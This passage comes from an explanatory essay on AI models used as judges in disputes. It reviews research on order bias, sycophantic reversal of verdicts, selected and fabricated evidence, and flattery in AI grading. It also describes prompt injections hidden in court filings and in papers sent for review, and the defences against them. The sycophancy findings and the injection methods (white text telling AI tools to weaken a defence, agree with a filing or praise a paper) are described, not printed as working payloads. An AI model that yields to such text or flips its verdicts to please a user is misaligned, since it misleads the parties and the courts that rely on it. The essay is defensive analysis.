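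Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs would then disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases, so the 11% in the table may be ordinary randomness. For Claude Sonnet the same calculation gives at most 6%, so the order of the arguments probably caused most of its 18%. Seven of the 20 judges also ruled significantly more often for the party in one position, two for the party presented first and five for the party presented second. Mistral Small ruled for the first party only 35% of the time.

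Claude models had a different weakness, which was giving way when a user disputed their verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier verdict. The increase ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points across all four Claude set-ups, while GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change its verdict. Suttle and Lillis blame sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. The problem largely disappears when two parties want opposite things, because the model has no single user to agree with. An assessor should therefore avoid discussing a provisional decision with one party alone. The American Arbitration Association's system is partly protected because the parties never see its draft award.

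### Substance and style

If stronger advocates win because they find better legal points, some persuadability is desirable. Suttle and Lillis tested whether legal points help an advocate win by having each advocate argue against itself and giving only one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won 56% to 68% of the time with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Legal content therefore matters, but these gains are small compared with the gap between the best and worst advocates.

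The judges were also easier to persuade on US cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis take this as a further hint that substance matters, because models have more information about US law and should be better at identifying sound US arguments. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference could come from the particular cases.

Other results suggest that some judges respond to the number of separate points each side makes, which shouldn't matter. Qwen3 judges favoured the side with more points, which won up to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer.

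Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and said which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their opinions are a rough standard at best. Suttle and Lillis did not test experienced human judges, who may also be swayed by a good advocate, so we can't tell whether a 60% win rate for the stronger advocate is too high.

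### True posts and unsupported conclusions

The advocates in this experiment argued openly for a side. A party can also try to persuade the judge without arguing, by choosing which facts the judge sees. The arithmetic of selection shows that well-chosen evidence may prove little. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models allow for this.

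One study used 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, the researchers selected and ordered true posts that made it look plausible, leaving out any post that stated it outright. They gave the posts to a model and asked what it concluded, then showed it the rumour for the first time and asked whether the posts supported it.

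Hu and colleagues tested 14 models: five from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, three generations of Claude Haiku, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three small DeepSeek-R1 models. Twelve of them accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, with GPT-4o at 77.4%. Some of the rumours were false and others unverified, so the figures measure how often models went beyond the evidence rather than how often they were wrong.

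The models made these errors by inferring links between facts. In one case, the posts said a police officer was present when an attack began and later that the officer had died. The model concluded that the officer was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another, posts about a siege included a count of 13 people, and the model reported 13 hostages.

In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported 80% or more confidence in its own first conclusion and then mistakenly accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs.

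An assessor cannot tell whether this kind of selection has misled it just by finding the post that influenced it most, because that post may be misleading or decisive. With six of the smaller models, Hu and colleagues found that deleting the most influential post reversed the verdict in 15.5% of the feeds they tested, compared with 4.8% for another post picked at random. But in artificial cases where the researchers knew the truth, individual posts had similarly uneven effects whether or not the evidence proved the conclusion.

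### Asking whether any single item proves the claim

Hu and colleagues therefore tried checking what the posts establish. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads each post and classifies it by whether it would prove the claim if accurate, only makes the claim more plausible, counts against the claim, or is irrelevant. For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make it more plausible that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice would prove it.

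The check then calculates how strongly the posts as a whole push the claim:

(proving posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) ÷ half the number of posts

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. If it is at least 0.5 and no single post proves the claim, the system issues a warning and tells the judge to treat the claim as unverified. For example, if three of eight posts are suggestive, one is opposing and four are irrelevant, the result is (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5, so the system issues the warning.

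Hu and colleagues tested the check on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, with two Qwen2.5 and two DeepSeek-R1 models as judges. The check raised the share of correct decisions by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. The gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points when they replaced the real names with fictional ones and regenerated the posts to make the models less likely to recognise the events.

Much of the gain may have come from models accepting fewer claims of every kind. Along with the warning, the judges received a new option, "uncertain", and for a rumour either "false" or "uncertain" counted as correct. About two thirds of the claims were rumours, so a judge that accepted nothing would have been right 66% of the time. With the check, the four models were right 68% to 77% of the time on the version with fictional names, and less often on the version with real names.

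The check also missed direct support for most of the true claims. It found a proving post for 38.8% of them and for 6.3% of the rumours. Finding one is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about six. Failing to find one is weak evidence against the claim, since it multiplies those odds by 61.2 ÷ 93.7, or 0.65. A claim that started at even odds would still have a 40% chance of being true.

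The warning appeared for 91.1% of the feeds that the researchers arranged around a rumour, but for only 4.4% of feeds of randomly chosen posts in chronological order. This comparison is of little use for assessing disputes, because honest parties also arrange their evidence to support a conclusion. When Hu and colleagues arranged posts around true claims in the same way, the posts promoted those claims about as strongly as the rumour posts promoted theirs (averages of 0.89 and 0.90).

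No single item would prove Laura's whole claim. The weather record confirms the power cut, the photographs show spoiled meat, and the receipts could show what Laura bought. The assessor can apply the check to each part of the claim and list the assumptions it has made to connect them, such as that the meat on the receipt is the meat in the photographs. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping this kind of record when one model passes summaries to another, because the later model may otherwise mistake a guess for a reported fact.

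### Fabricated evidence

Selected evidence is material that the assessor could verify. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues studied fabricated evidence, which disclosure games rule out. They collected 4,800 false claims based on news articles, at three levels of difficulty, and gave models made-up supporting reports that were hard to disprove. The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and the reports raised these ratings by an average of 93.0%.

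The table shows the average ratings for the hardest claims. For the last two columns, another model first read the evidence and added a warning about its intended effect.

| Model | No evidence | Fabricated evidence | With a warning by GPT-5 | With a warning by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 3.37 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.44 | 2.99 |
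| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 3.36 | 2.71 |
| Qwen-Turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 3.36 | – | – |

Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-32B, with similar results. GPT-5 was no safer than much older models. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to 800 requests for advice, often from cautious to riskier advice.

Part of the rise in belief is reasonable, because a reader who can't check a report and has no reason to suspect its author should find the claim more likely after reading it. But an assessor knows that an interested party supplied the report, and should treat an untraceable expert's statement as a soft claim.

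The warnings lowered every model's belief, by 8.4% to 40.9%. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, but it had also written the fabricated evidence, and a real assessor usually won't have help from the model that fabricated the evidence. Warnings by Qwen2.5-72B reduced belief by only 11.0% on average.

These figures are for false claims, and the method could easily reduce belief in true ones too. It relies on the evidence having a recognisable purpose, and GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated pieces as supporting the claim they came with. In a dispute, honest evidence also supports the claim of the party who submits it, so warning the assessor only that a document favours Laura adds no information. Tracing the document to an independent source, such as the shop that issued the receipt, would be more useful.

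### Persuasive language in graded answers

Persuasion should matter least in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong however its author describes it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as flattery or appeals to authority, to incorrect solutions to problems from six sets. Fourteen models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families then graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

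Every model gave higher scores in at least some of the tests. Among the four judges that Hwang and colleagues describe in detail, the largest average increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one problem set rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the four. Its scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set, by at most 4.2%, and fell in the other 28. An appeal to what most people think lowered its scores on all six sets. Persuasive language can therefore lower scores as well as raise them, and its effect depends on the judge.

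The judges' basic accuracy was a bigger problem than persuasion. Before any attempt to persuade them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the incorrect solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 points out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. Some partial credit may be fair, but flattery should have little effect on a grader that reliably finds the mistake.

A small increase in score can change which of two close answers wins. When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding the most effective kind of persuasive sentence to one group of solutions raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. When the same model graded solutions one at a time, combining two techniques raised scores by up to 10.6%.

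Hwang and colleagues told this model to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. The instruction weakened some persuasion techniques but had no effect on others. A safer defence is to remove the persuasive sentences before grading. For a mathematical solution, software could give the model only the steps of the calculation. This is harder for legal arguments, where the reasoning and the rhetoric may be in the same sentence.

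### Both orders, more reasoning and more judges

The simplest remedy is to judge each case twice, swapping the order of the arguments. If the verdicts differ, the assessor can refer the case to a person or apply the burden of proof. The verdicts would differ in about one case in nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in more than half for GPT-5 nano, which is a good reason not to use GPT-5 nano as a judge. Swapping doubles the computation and doesn't correct for an advocate's skill, which is the same in either position. Hwang and colleagues averaged over both orders when they compared pairs of solutions, and the persuasive sentences still swayed the judges.

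More reasoning has mixed effects:

- In Suttle and Lillis, more reasoning made the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons. Most of the smaller ones became more persuadable, possibly because they got better at telling a strong argument from a weak one.
- In Hu and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the acceptance of rumours from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.
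- Wan and colleagues found that Qwen-Turbo's belief in false claims was 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on.
- In Hwang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasive language, because the model repeated that language in its justification.

A model that reasons only from what a party gave it can make a story more convincing even though the evidence for it is still weak. Reasoning is more useful when it leads to a test, as it did for the successful judges in the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues. An operator should therefore ask the model which facts it would need to verify, and give it a way to check them.

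Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same posts and took a majority vote. Depending on the model family, the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours. A separate judge, a DeepSeek-R1 model, read the posts and the five copies' reports and accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

Voting can make errors more likely. If five judges each have a 70% chance of making a given error, and their errors are independent, the majority makes it 84% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is wrong 70% of the time, as often as a single judge. Voting reduces errors only when each judge is right more than half the time and the judges differ enough to correct one another. This fits the results of Carro and colleagues, whose panels of different models improved after discussion while a panel of identical ones got worse. But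 even different models can be misled in the same way if a party chose everything they read. Having one judge obtain a document from an independent source may help more than adding four judges who read the same file.

The models in these experiments are older than the best now available. The newest judge in Suttle and Lillis was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Hu and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku's acceptance of rumours fell from 91.5% to 42.4% over three generations, which suggests that newer models may do better, but GPT-5's response to fabricated evidence suggests that they don't always. An operator can easily repeat the order test and the one-sided test on any new model, since neither requires knowing the right answers.

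### Scoring shared information instead of quality

All of these remedies still have a model judge which argument or answer is better. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) instead ask the model whether two texts describe the same source.

Suppose several AI systems each summarise the same 200-page claim file, and nobody has time to check the summaries. A scoring model sees pairs of summaries, some of the same file and some of different files, and says which is which. The score is

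share of matching pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1

If the model recognises 90% of the matching pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives a score of 0. A summary made up of polished generalities could describe almost any file, so the model will confuse matching and mismatched pairs, and the score will be low. Leaving out important details also lowers the score.

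The method relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If X is a summary, Y is an independent summary of the same file, and X′ is any rewriting of X by someone who doesn't look at the file again, then

information shared by X′ and Y ≤ information shared by X and Y

Flattery and elegant wording can't add information about the file, so in theory they can't raise the score.

Robertson and Koyejo tested their method against writers who altered their texts to mislead the scorer. They measured how often the method ranked a faithful text above a problematic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.70 to 0.77 in this test, while models that judged quality directly scored 0.54 to 0.67. Both approaches used the same underlying models, so the difference came from what the models were asked.

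They chose this score over the more familiar Shannon information because it needs fewer examples. They prove that, in the worst case, doubling the number of pairs lets any method reliably certify only two more bits of Shannon information. Their own score can't exceed 1, and a moderate number of pairs is enough to certify values close to 1.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared such methods with AI judges on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tested whether a score agrees with human ratings, whether it falls when someone removes information, and whether it avoids rising when someone rewrites the text to gain points without adding information. AI judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate. The most robust method overall was a new one that measures shared information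 statement by statement. An operator who tests a judge only against human ratings could therefore choose one that works well until parties learn how to exploit it.

However, measuring shared information does not test whether statements are true. Two witnesses who agree on a false story would still score well. A witness who always says the opposite of what happened provides as much information, in the mathematical sense, as an honest one, because a listener who knew the pattern could reverse every statement. Robertson and Koyejo also acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if writers add matching but unhelpful material to their texts.

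The method also needs at least two independent accounts of the same thing. An assessor could use it to compare several AI summaries of a file, or reports by experts neither party chose, but would have nothing to compare with Laura's account of the refrigerator.

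## Instructions hidden in the evidence

The judges in the last section could be gullible, but they were still deciding which side was right. A party can also hide an instruction in a document to give the assessor a different task.

### Changing the rule instead of the belief

An assessor has a belief about the case and a rule that turns the belief into a verdict, such as "pay if the claim is more likely true than false". In a disclosure game, the rule is fixed, and a party chooses its evidence with that rule in mind but can change only the belief. A party that hides a prompt injection in its evidence is trying to replace the rule.

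Persuasion has a limit that injection lacks. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 60% of cases, because the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty. If the judge obeyed every hidden instruction to convict, the prosecutor would win every case.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, describe an AI judge as a function

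R = P(X, C)

where X is the material to judge, C is the context, which includes the instructions and criteria, and R is the verdict. The formula keeps X and C apart, but a language model reads both as one text. If it takes a sentence in X for part of C, the party who wrote that sentence has helped to write the assessor's instructions. Game theory usually assumes that this can't happen, and the MixTalk experiments excluded such messages.

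### Hidden text in Brazilian courts

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a worker's petition. Sagin quotes the judgment in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the bar association of Mato Grosso. The instruction was to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the most likely target was an AI tool that the employer's lawyer might use to draft a reply.

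An instruction of this kind can mislead an assessor that never reads it. If the employer's AI obeys the instruction, the employer fails to challenge a doubtful document. The assessor relies on the employer's objections, so it may take the silence as a sign that the document is sound.

In this case the employer filed no defence, so the instruction had no effect. The judge held that the attempt was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not any AI read it. The fine was 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250, half the legal maximum. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but the judge ruled that this protection doesn't cover sabotage. The client paid nothing, and the court granted part of the claim.

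Accounts differ on who found the text. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed irregularities in the document and changed the font colour. A court statement in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) says that Galileu, the labour courts' AI tool, detected the text, kept it out of its own processing and alerted the user, and that the judge then examined it before acting. The regional court that issued the statement developed Galileu, so it has an interest in showing that the tool works.

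More cases followed within weeks:

- In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer, as PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports.
- The bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer during an investigation, without waiting for the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).
- A labour court in Bahia fined a lawyer after Galileu flagged hidden text, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

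In September, software at Brazil's Supreme Court detected text hidden in a lawyer's filing, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, describes two identical hidden passages that argued the client's side for more than 400 words and suggested how the case should end. Two justices voted for a fine of R$3,242. The lawyer admitted hiding the text but said that his client hadn't known about it and that he had acted in distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Most of the passage was ordinary advocacy that he could have filed openly, but hiding it kept the other side from answering.

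A week later, one of the same justices fined another lawyer R$5,000, as Maia (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*. This lawyer says he didn't know the instruction was in the document, and has appealed. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) cites a count of 83 cases across Brazilian courts. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that the Superior Court of Justice, which ranks just below the Supreme Court in most matters, has found hidden commands in at least 40 filings.

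### The Connecticut plaintiff

*Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on 6 August 2026, appears to be the first American ruling to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). The judge noticed unusual white space while reviewing the file on paper. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had hidden instructions there for AI systems to agree with the filing and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error.

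*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length the decision sanctioning a plaintiff who hid instructions to AI in court filings. After the court warned the plaintiff about the hidden text, the plaintiff hid more in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff said that the first instruction was an audit of whether the court really read the filings and that the later messages were a joke, but the judge didn't find this credible. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling, but the judge held that the attempt itself was wrong.

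Connecticut's rule on AI in court filings requires people to verify what their AI tools produce. It doesn't cover people who tamper with what someone else's tool reads, so the judge relied on the court's general authority over its own proceedings. The decision compares the hidden text to a private conversation with the judge, which the other side can't hear or answer. The plaintiff must now file on paper instead of electronically, but the lawsuit continues.

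In an email quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), the plaintiff defended the audit by arguing that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the instruction, or an AI system read it and the audit had succeeded. But the audit would also count as a success if the AI obeyed the instruction and the plaintiff won a motion that should have failed. Someone who only wanted to detect AI could have asked for a harmless sign, such as an odd word in the summary.

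### Research papers under review

Scientists had faced the same argument a year earlier. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online before publication. The papers came from 14 institutions, and the instructions asked AI reviewers for positive reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave the work to AI. A co-author of another paper called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

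ICML responded that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. It barred reviewers from having AI write their reviews, but the organisers held that this did not excuse the misconduct, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is supposed to refuse it. They accepted hidden prompts meant only to detect AI-written reviews. This distinction is also useful for courts because it depends on what the text would have achieved if nobody had found it, not on what its author later says it was for.

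### How often injections work

The cases can't show how often injections succeed, because courts can only report the attempts they find, and a successful one may leave a summary that looks normal. The injected text affected no ruling in Connecticut or Parauapebas. Tests are more informative. Some lawyers have hidden instructions in documents to see how AI models react, and Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that some models quickly flagged them, while others didn't.

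Developers run larger tests, such as the benchmark of strong attacks on tool-using AI systems in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and more than 60% of the time with a hundred. The benchmark did not cover AI judges, whose task gives attackers different opportunities.

Even a litigant who can file a document only once can practice on the assessor's model first if they have access to it, so the figures for repeated attempts may be more relevant. The single-attempt rate still matters for an insurer with many claims, since 1,000 attempts at a 5% success rate would produce about 50 successes.

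Defences also look better when the attacker doesn't know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to get around each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. An operator should ask whether a test let the attackers adapt to the defence. Newer models may resist better, so the operator also needs to repeat such tests on the model and documents it uses.

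### Reading only what a person can see

The documented attempts relied on a difference between the page a person sees and the text software extracts from the file. In June 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, published guidance on this problem, *Nota Técnica n. 2635739*. It recommends that software record the size, colour, contrast, position and layer of every piece of text. The AI then works mainly from what an ordinary reader could see. The software sets the rest aside, notes why, and keeps it for a person to examine, because deleting it silently would destroy evidence of the attempt.

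Another method is to turn each page into an image and have the AI read only the image. According to Sagin, this defeats invisible text, but most court systems extract the text directly because the file already contains it. Sagin also suggests copying the whole document into a plain text editor, where white text turns black, which anyone can do in a few seconds.

Hidden text is sometimes harmless. Scanned documents, for example, often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. Software can compare that layer with the image and flag the document only if the two differ.

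The comparison also can't detect visible instructions that nobody reads. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance from the CIJMG, a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, warns of instructions in image captions, bibliographies and the last pages of long documents. A person could see all of these, so a filter based on visibility would let them through.

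### Marking submissions as data

A system can label everything the parties submit as material to analyse and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. The CNJ recommends this, and Sagin offers lawyers a short version to put in front of their own requests. Adding the label takes almost no effort. But the label is also text that the model has to interpret, so the model is less likely to follow instructions in the evidence but still might.

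The CIJMG's suggested wording for such a defence can create a new problem. The CIJMG sensibly suggests telling the AI to ignore hidden commands and report them prominently. But it also suggests having the AI draft a section of the ruling that condemns the party who inserted the text, sets the maximum fine and refers the matter to the bar and the prosecutors. Elsewhere in the same guidance, it advises judges never to let AI weigh evidence and to question a party before imposing this kind of fine. Someone who slipped hidden text into an opponent's document could get the court's AI to draft the opponent's punishment. Galileu's reported behaviour in Parauapebas was safer, because it described what it had found and left the consequences to the judge.

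### Limiting what an obedient model can do

An operator can also assume that some injections will work and try to limit the damage they do. The CNJ recommends preparing documents in a system separate from the AI that writes the answer. It also recommends restricting the answer to fixed fields, such as the main facts, the requests and the points in dispute, preferably with page references.

A stricter version uses two models. One reads Laura's receipts and fills in the shop, the date, the items and the amount. The other decides the claim from those fields and never sees the receipts. None of the fields can hold an instruction to approve the claim, so the second model doesn't receive it. The first model might still obey an instruction to report AUD 250 instead of AUD 180, but this would misstate the evidence rather than change the rule for deciding the claim, and software can check the amount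 against the receipt.

Omissions by the first model are harder to notice. Some material, such as a claimant's argument, also doesn't fit into narrow fields. A field for the argument can carry an instruction through to the second model, but without that field the second model doesn't receive Laura's reasons for thinking the policy covers the food. The method suits invoices and weather records better than legal reasoning.

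Filters on the AI's output have a similar weakness. They can stop a summarising tool from revealing confidential data or from writing something that looks like a ruling. But as the CNJ acknowledges, a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. The CIJMG proposes that a second AI check the first one's work for signs of manipulation, but if the second AI reads the same documents, the hidden text can include instructions for it too.

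### Showing the parties what the assessor read

The insurer has more reason than anyone to notice that a summary leaves out its best argument. The assessor can use this incentive by giving both sides the exact text the AI received and any summaries it wrote. Letting parties correct only the summaries, as the American Arbitration Association does, might not be enough, because a hidden instruction could affect the later analysis without changing the summaries.

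This works only if the opponent takes part and looks carefully. The employer in Parauapebas never replied. An opponent might also give the text to its own AI, which could follow the same instruction. Software should therefore search for hidden text before either side's AI reads the file.

Courts mention human review more often than any other defence. The CIJMG expects critical reading by a judge's staff to neutralise any injection that gets past the filters. But the CNJ warns that in busy courts, review can become a formality unless the reviewers also have records of what the AI did, the sources of each statement and a list of suspicious passages. Someone who checks only whether a summary reads well can't tell what is missing from it. The Connecticut judge found the hidden text by looking at the filing itself.

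### What an attempt proves about the merits

If the assessor finds a hidden instruction in Laura's file, the discovery may seem to show that her claim is weak, since someone with good evidence has less need to cheat.

In an invented example, parties with weak cases might hide instructions 5% of the time and parties with strong cases 1% of the time. Finding an instruction would then multiply the odds that the case is strong by 1/5, lowering the probability from 50% to about 17%. Finding none would raise it from 50% to only 51%, because 99% of strong cases and 95% of weak ones contain no instruction.

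This calculation assumes that Laura wrote the instruction. But a document may pass through a shop, a lawyer and an office assistant, and its author may have started from someone else's template. The insurer might also have had a chance to alter the file. The table, again using invented rates, shows what happens if other people sometimes plant the text.

| Who hides instructions | Found in weak cases | Found in strong cases | Probability that the case is strong |
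|---|---|---|---|
| Only the party | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Also outsiders, in 2% of all cases | 7% | 3% | 30% |
| Also the opponent, in 4% of strong cases | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Also the opponent, in 9% of strong cases | 5% | 10% | 67% |

In the last two rows, the opponent plants text only when the claim is strong, because that is when it most needs to discredit the claimant. In the last row, the discovery makes Laura's claim more likely to be strong. An assessor can't tell which row applies from the hidden text alone. If it treats every attempt as proof of a weak case, it gives opponents a reason to plant more text, which makes each discovery weaker evidence.

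Knowing who wrote the hidden instruction doesn't always help an assessor judge whether the case is weak. At Parauapebas and in the first Supreme Court case, the courts held the lawyers responsible, not their clients. A lawyer who puts the same instruction into every petition does so in strong and weak cases alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The Supreme Court lawyer's explanation was that no lower court had examined the argument, which could frustrate someone with a good case too. Even if Laura did write the instruction, a receipt that the shop has confirmed is still good evidence of what she bought.

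### Punishing the conduct instead

In both Parauapebas and Connecticut, the judge punished the attempt but did not decide the case on that basis. To do this, a court has to find out who inserted the text and whether they meant to. It can examine drafts, the file's history and the party's explanation, and then penalize the person responsible. If the Parauapebas judge had rejected the claim because of the hidden text, a worker could have lost R$842,500 for something the lawyers did.

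A fine may still be too small. Suppose an undetected injection would win an otherwise hopeless claim one time in twenty. Under the deterrence condition, a fine of 10% of the claim is enough only if courts catch more than a third of attempts. If the injection would work half the time, they would have to catch more than five in six. Better defences make a given fine more effective because they expose more attempts and make undetected ones less likely to succeed.

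Even when it is certain who wrote the hidden instruction, ignoring the attempt when judging the merits makes verdicts only slightly less accurate. With the first set of invented rates, 3% of cases contain hidden text, and ruling against the parties who hid it would be right 83% of the time. If the assessor had no other evidence and would otherwise be guessing, this would raise the share of correct verdicts by only one percentage point. An assessor that finds an instruction gains more by discarding whatever it wrote after reading the affected document, keeping the original for a person to investigate, and deciding the claim again from a clean copy.
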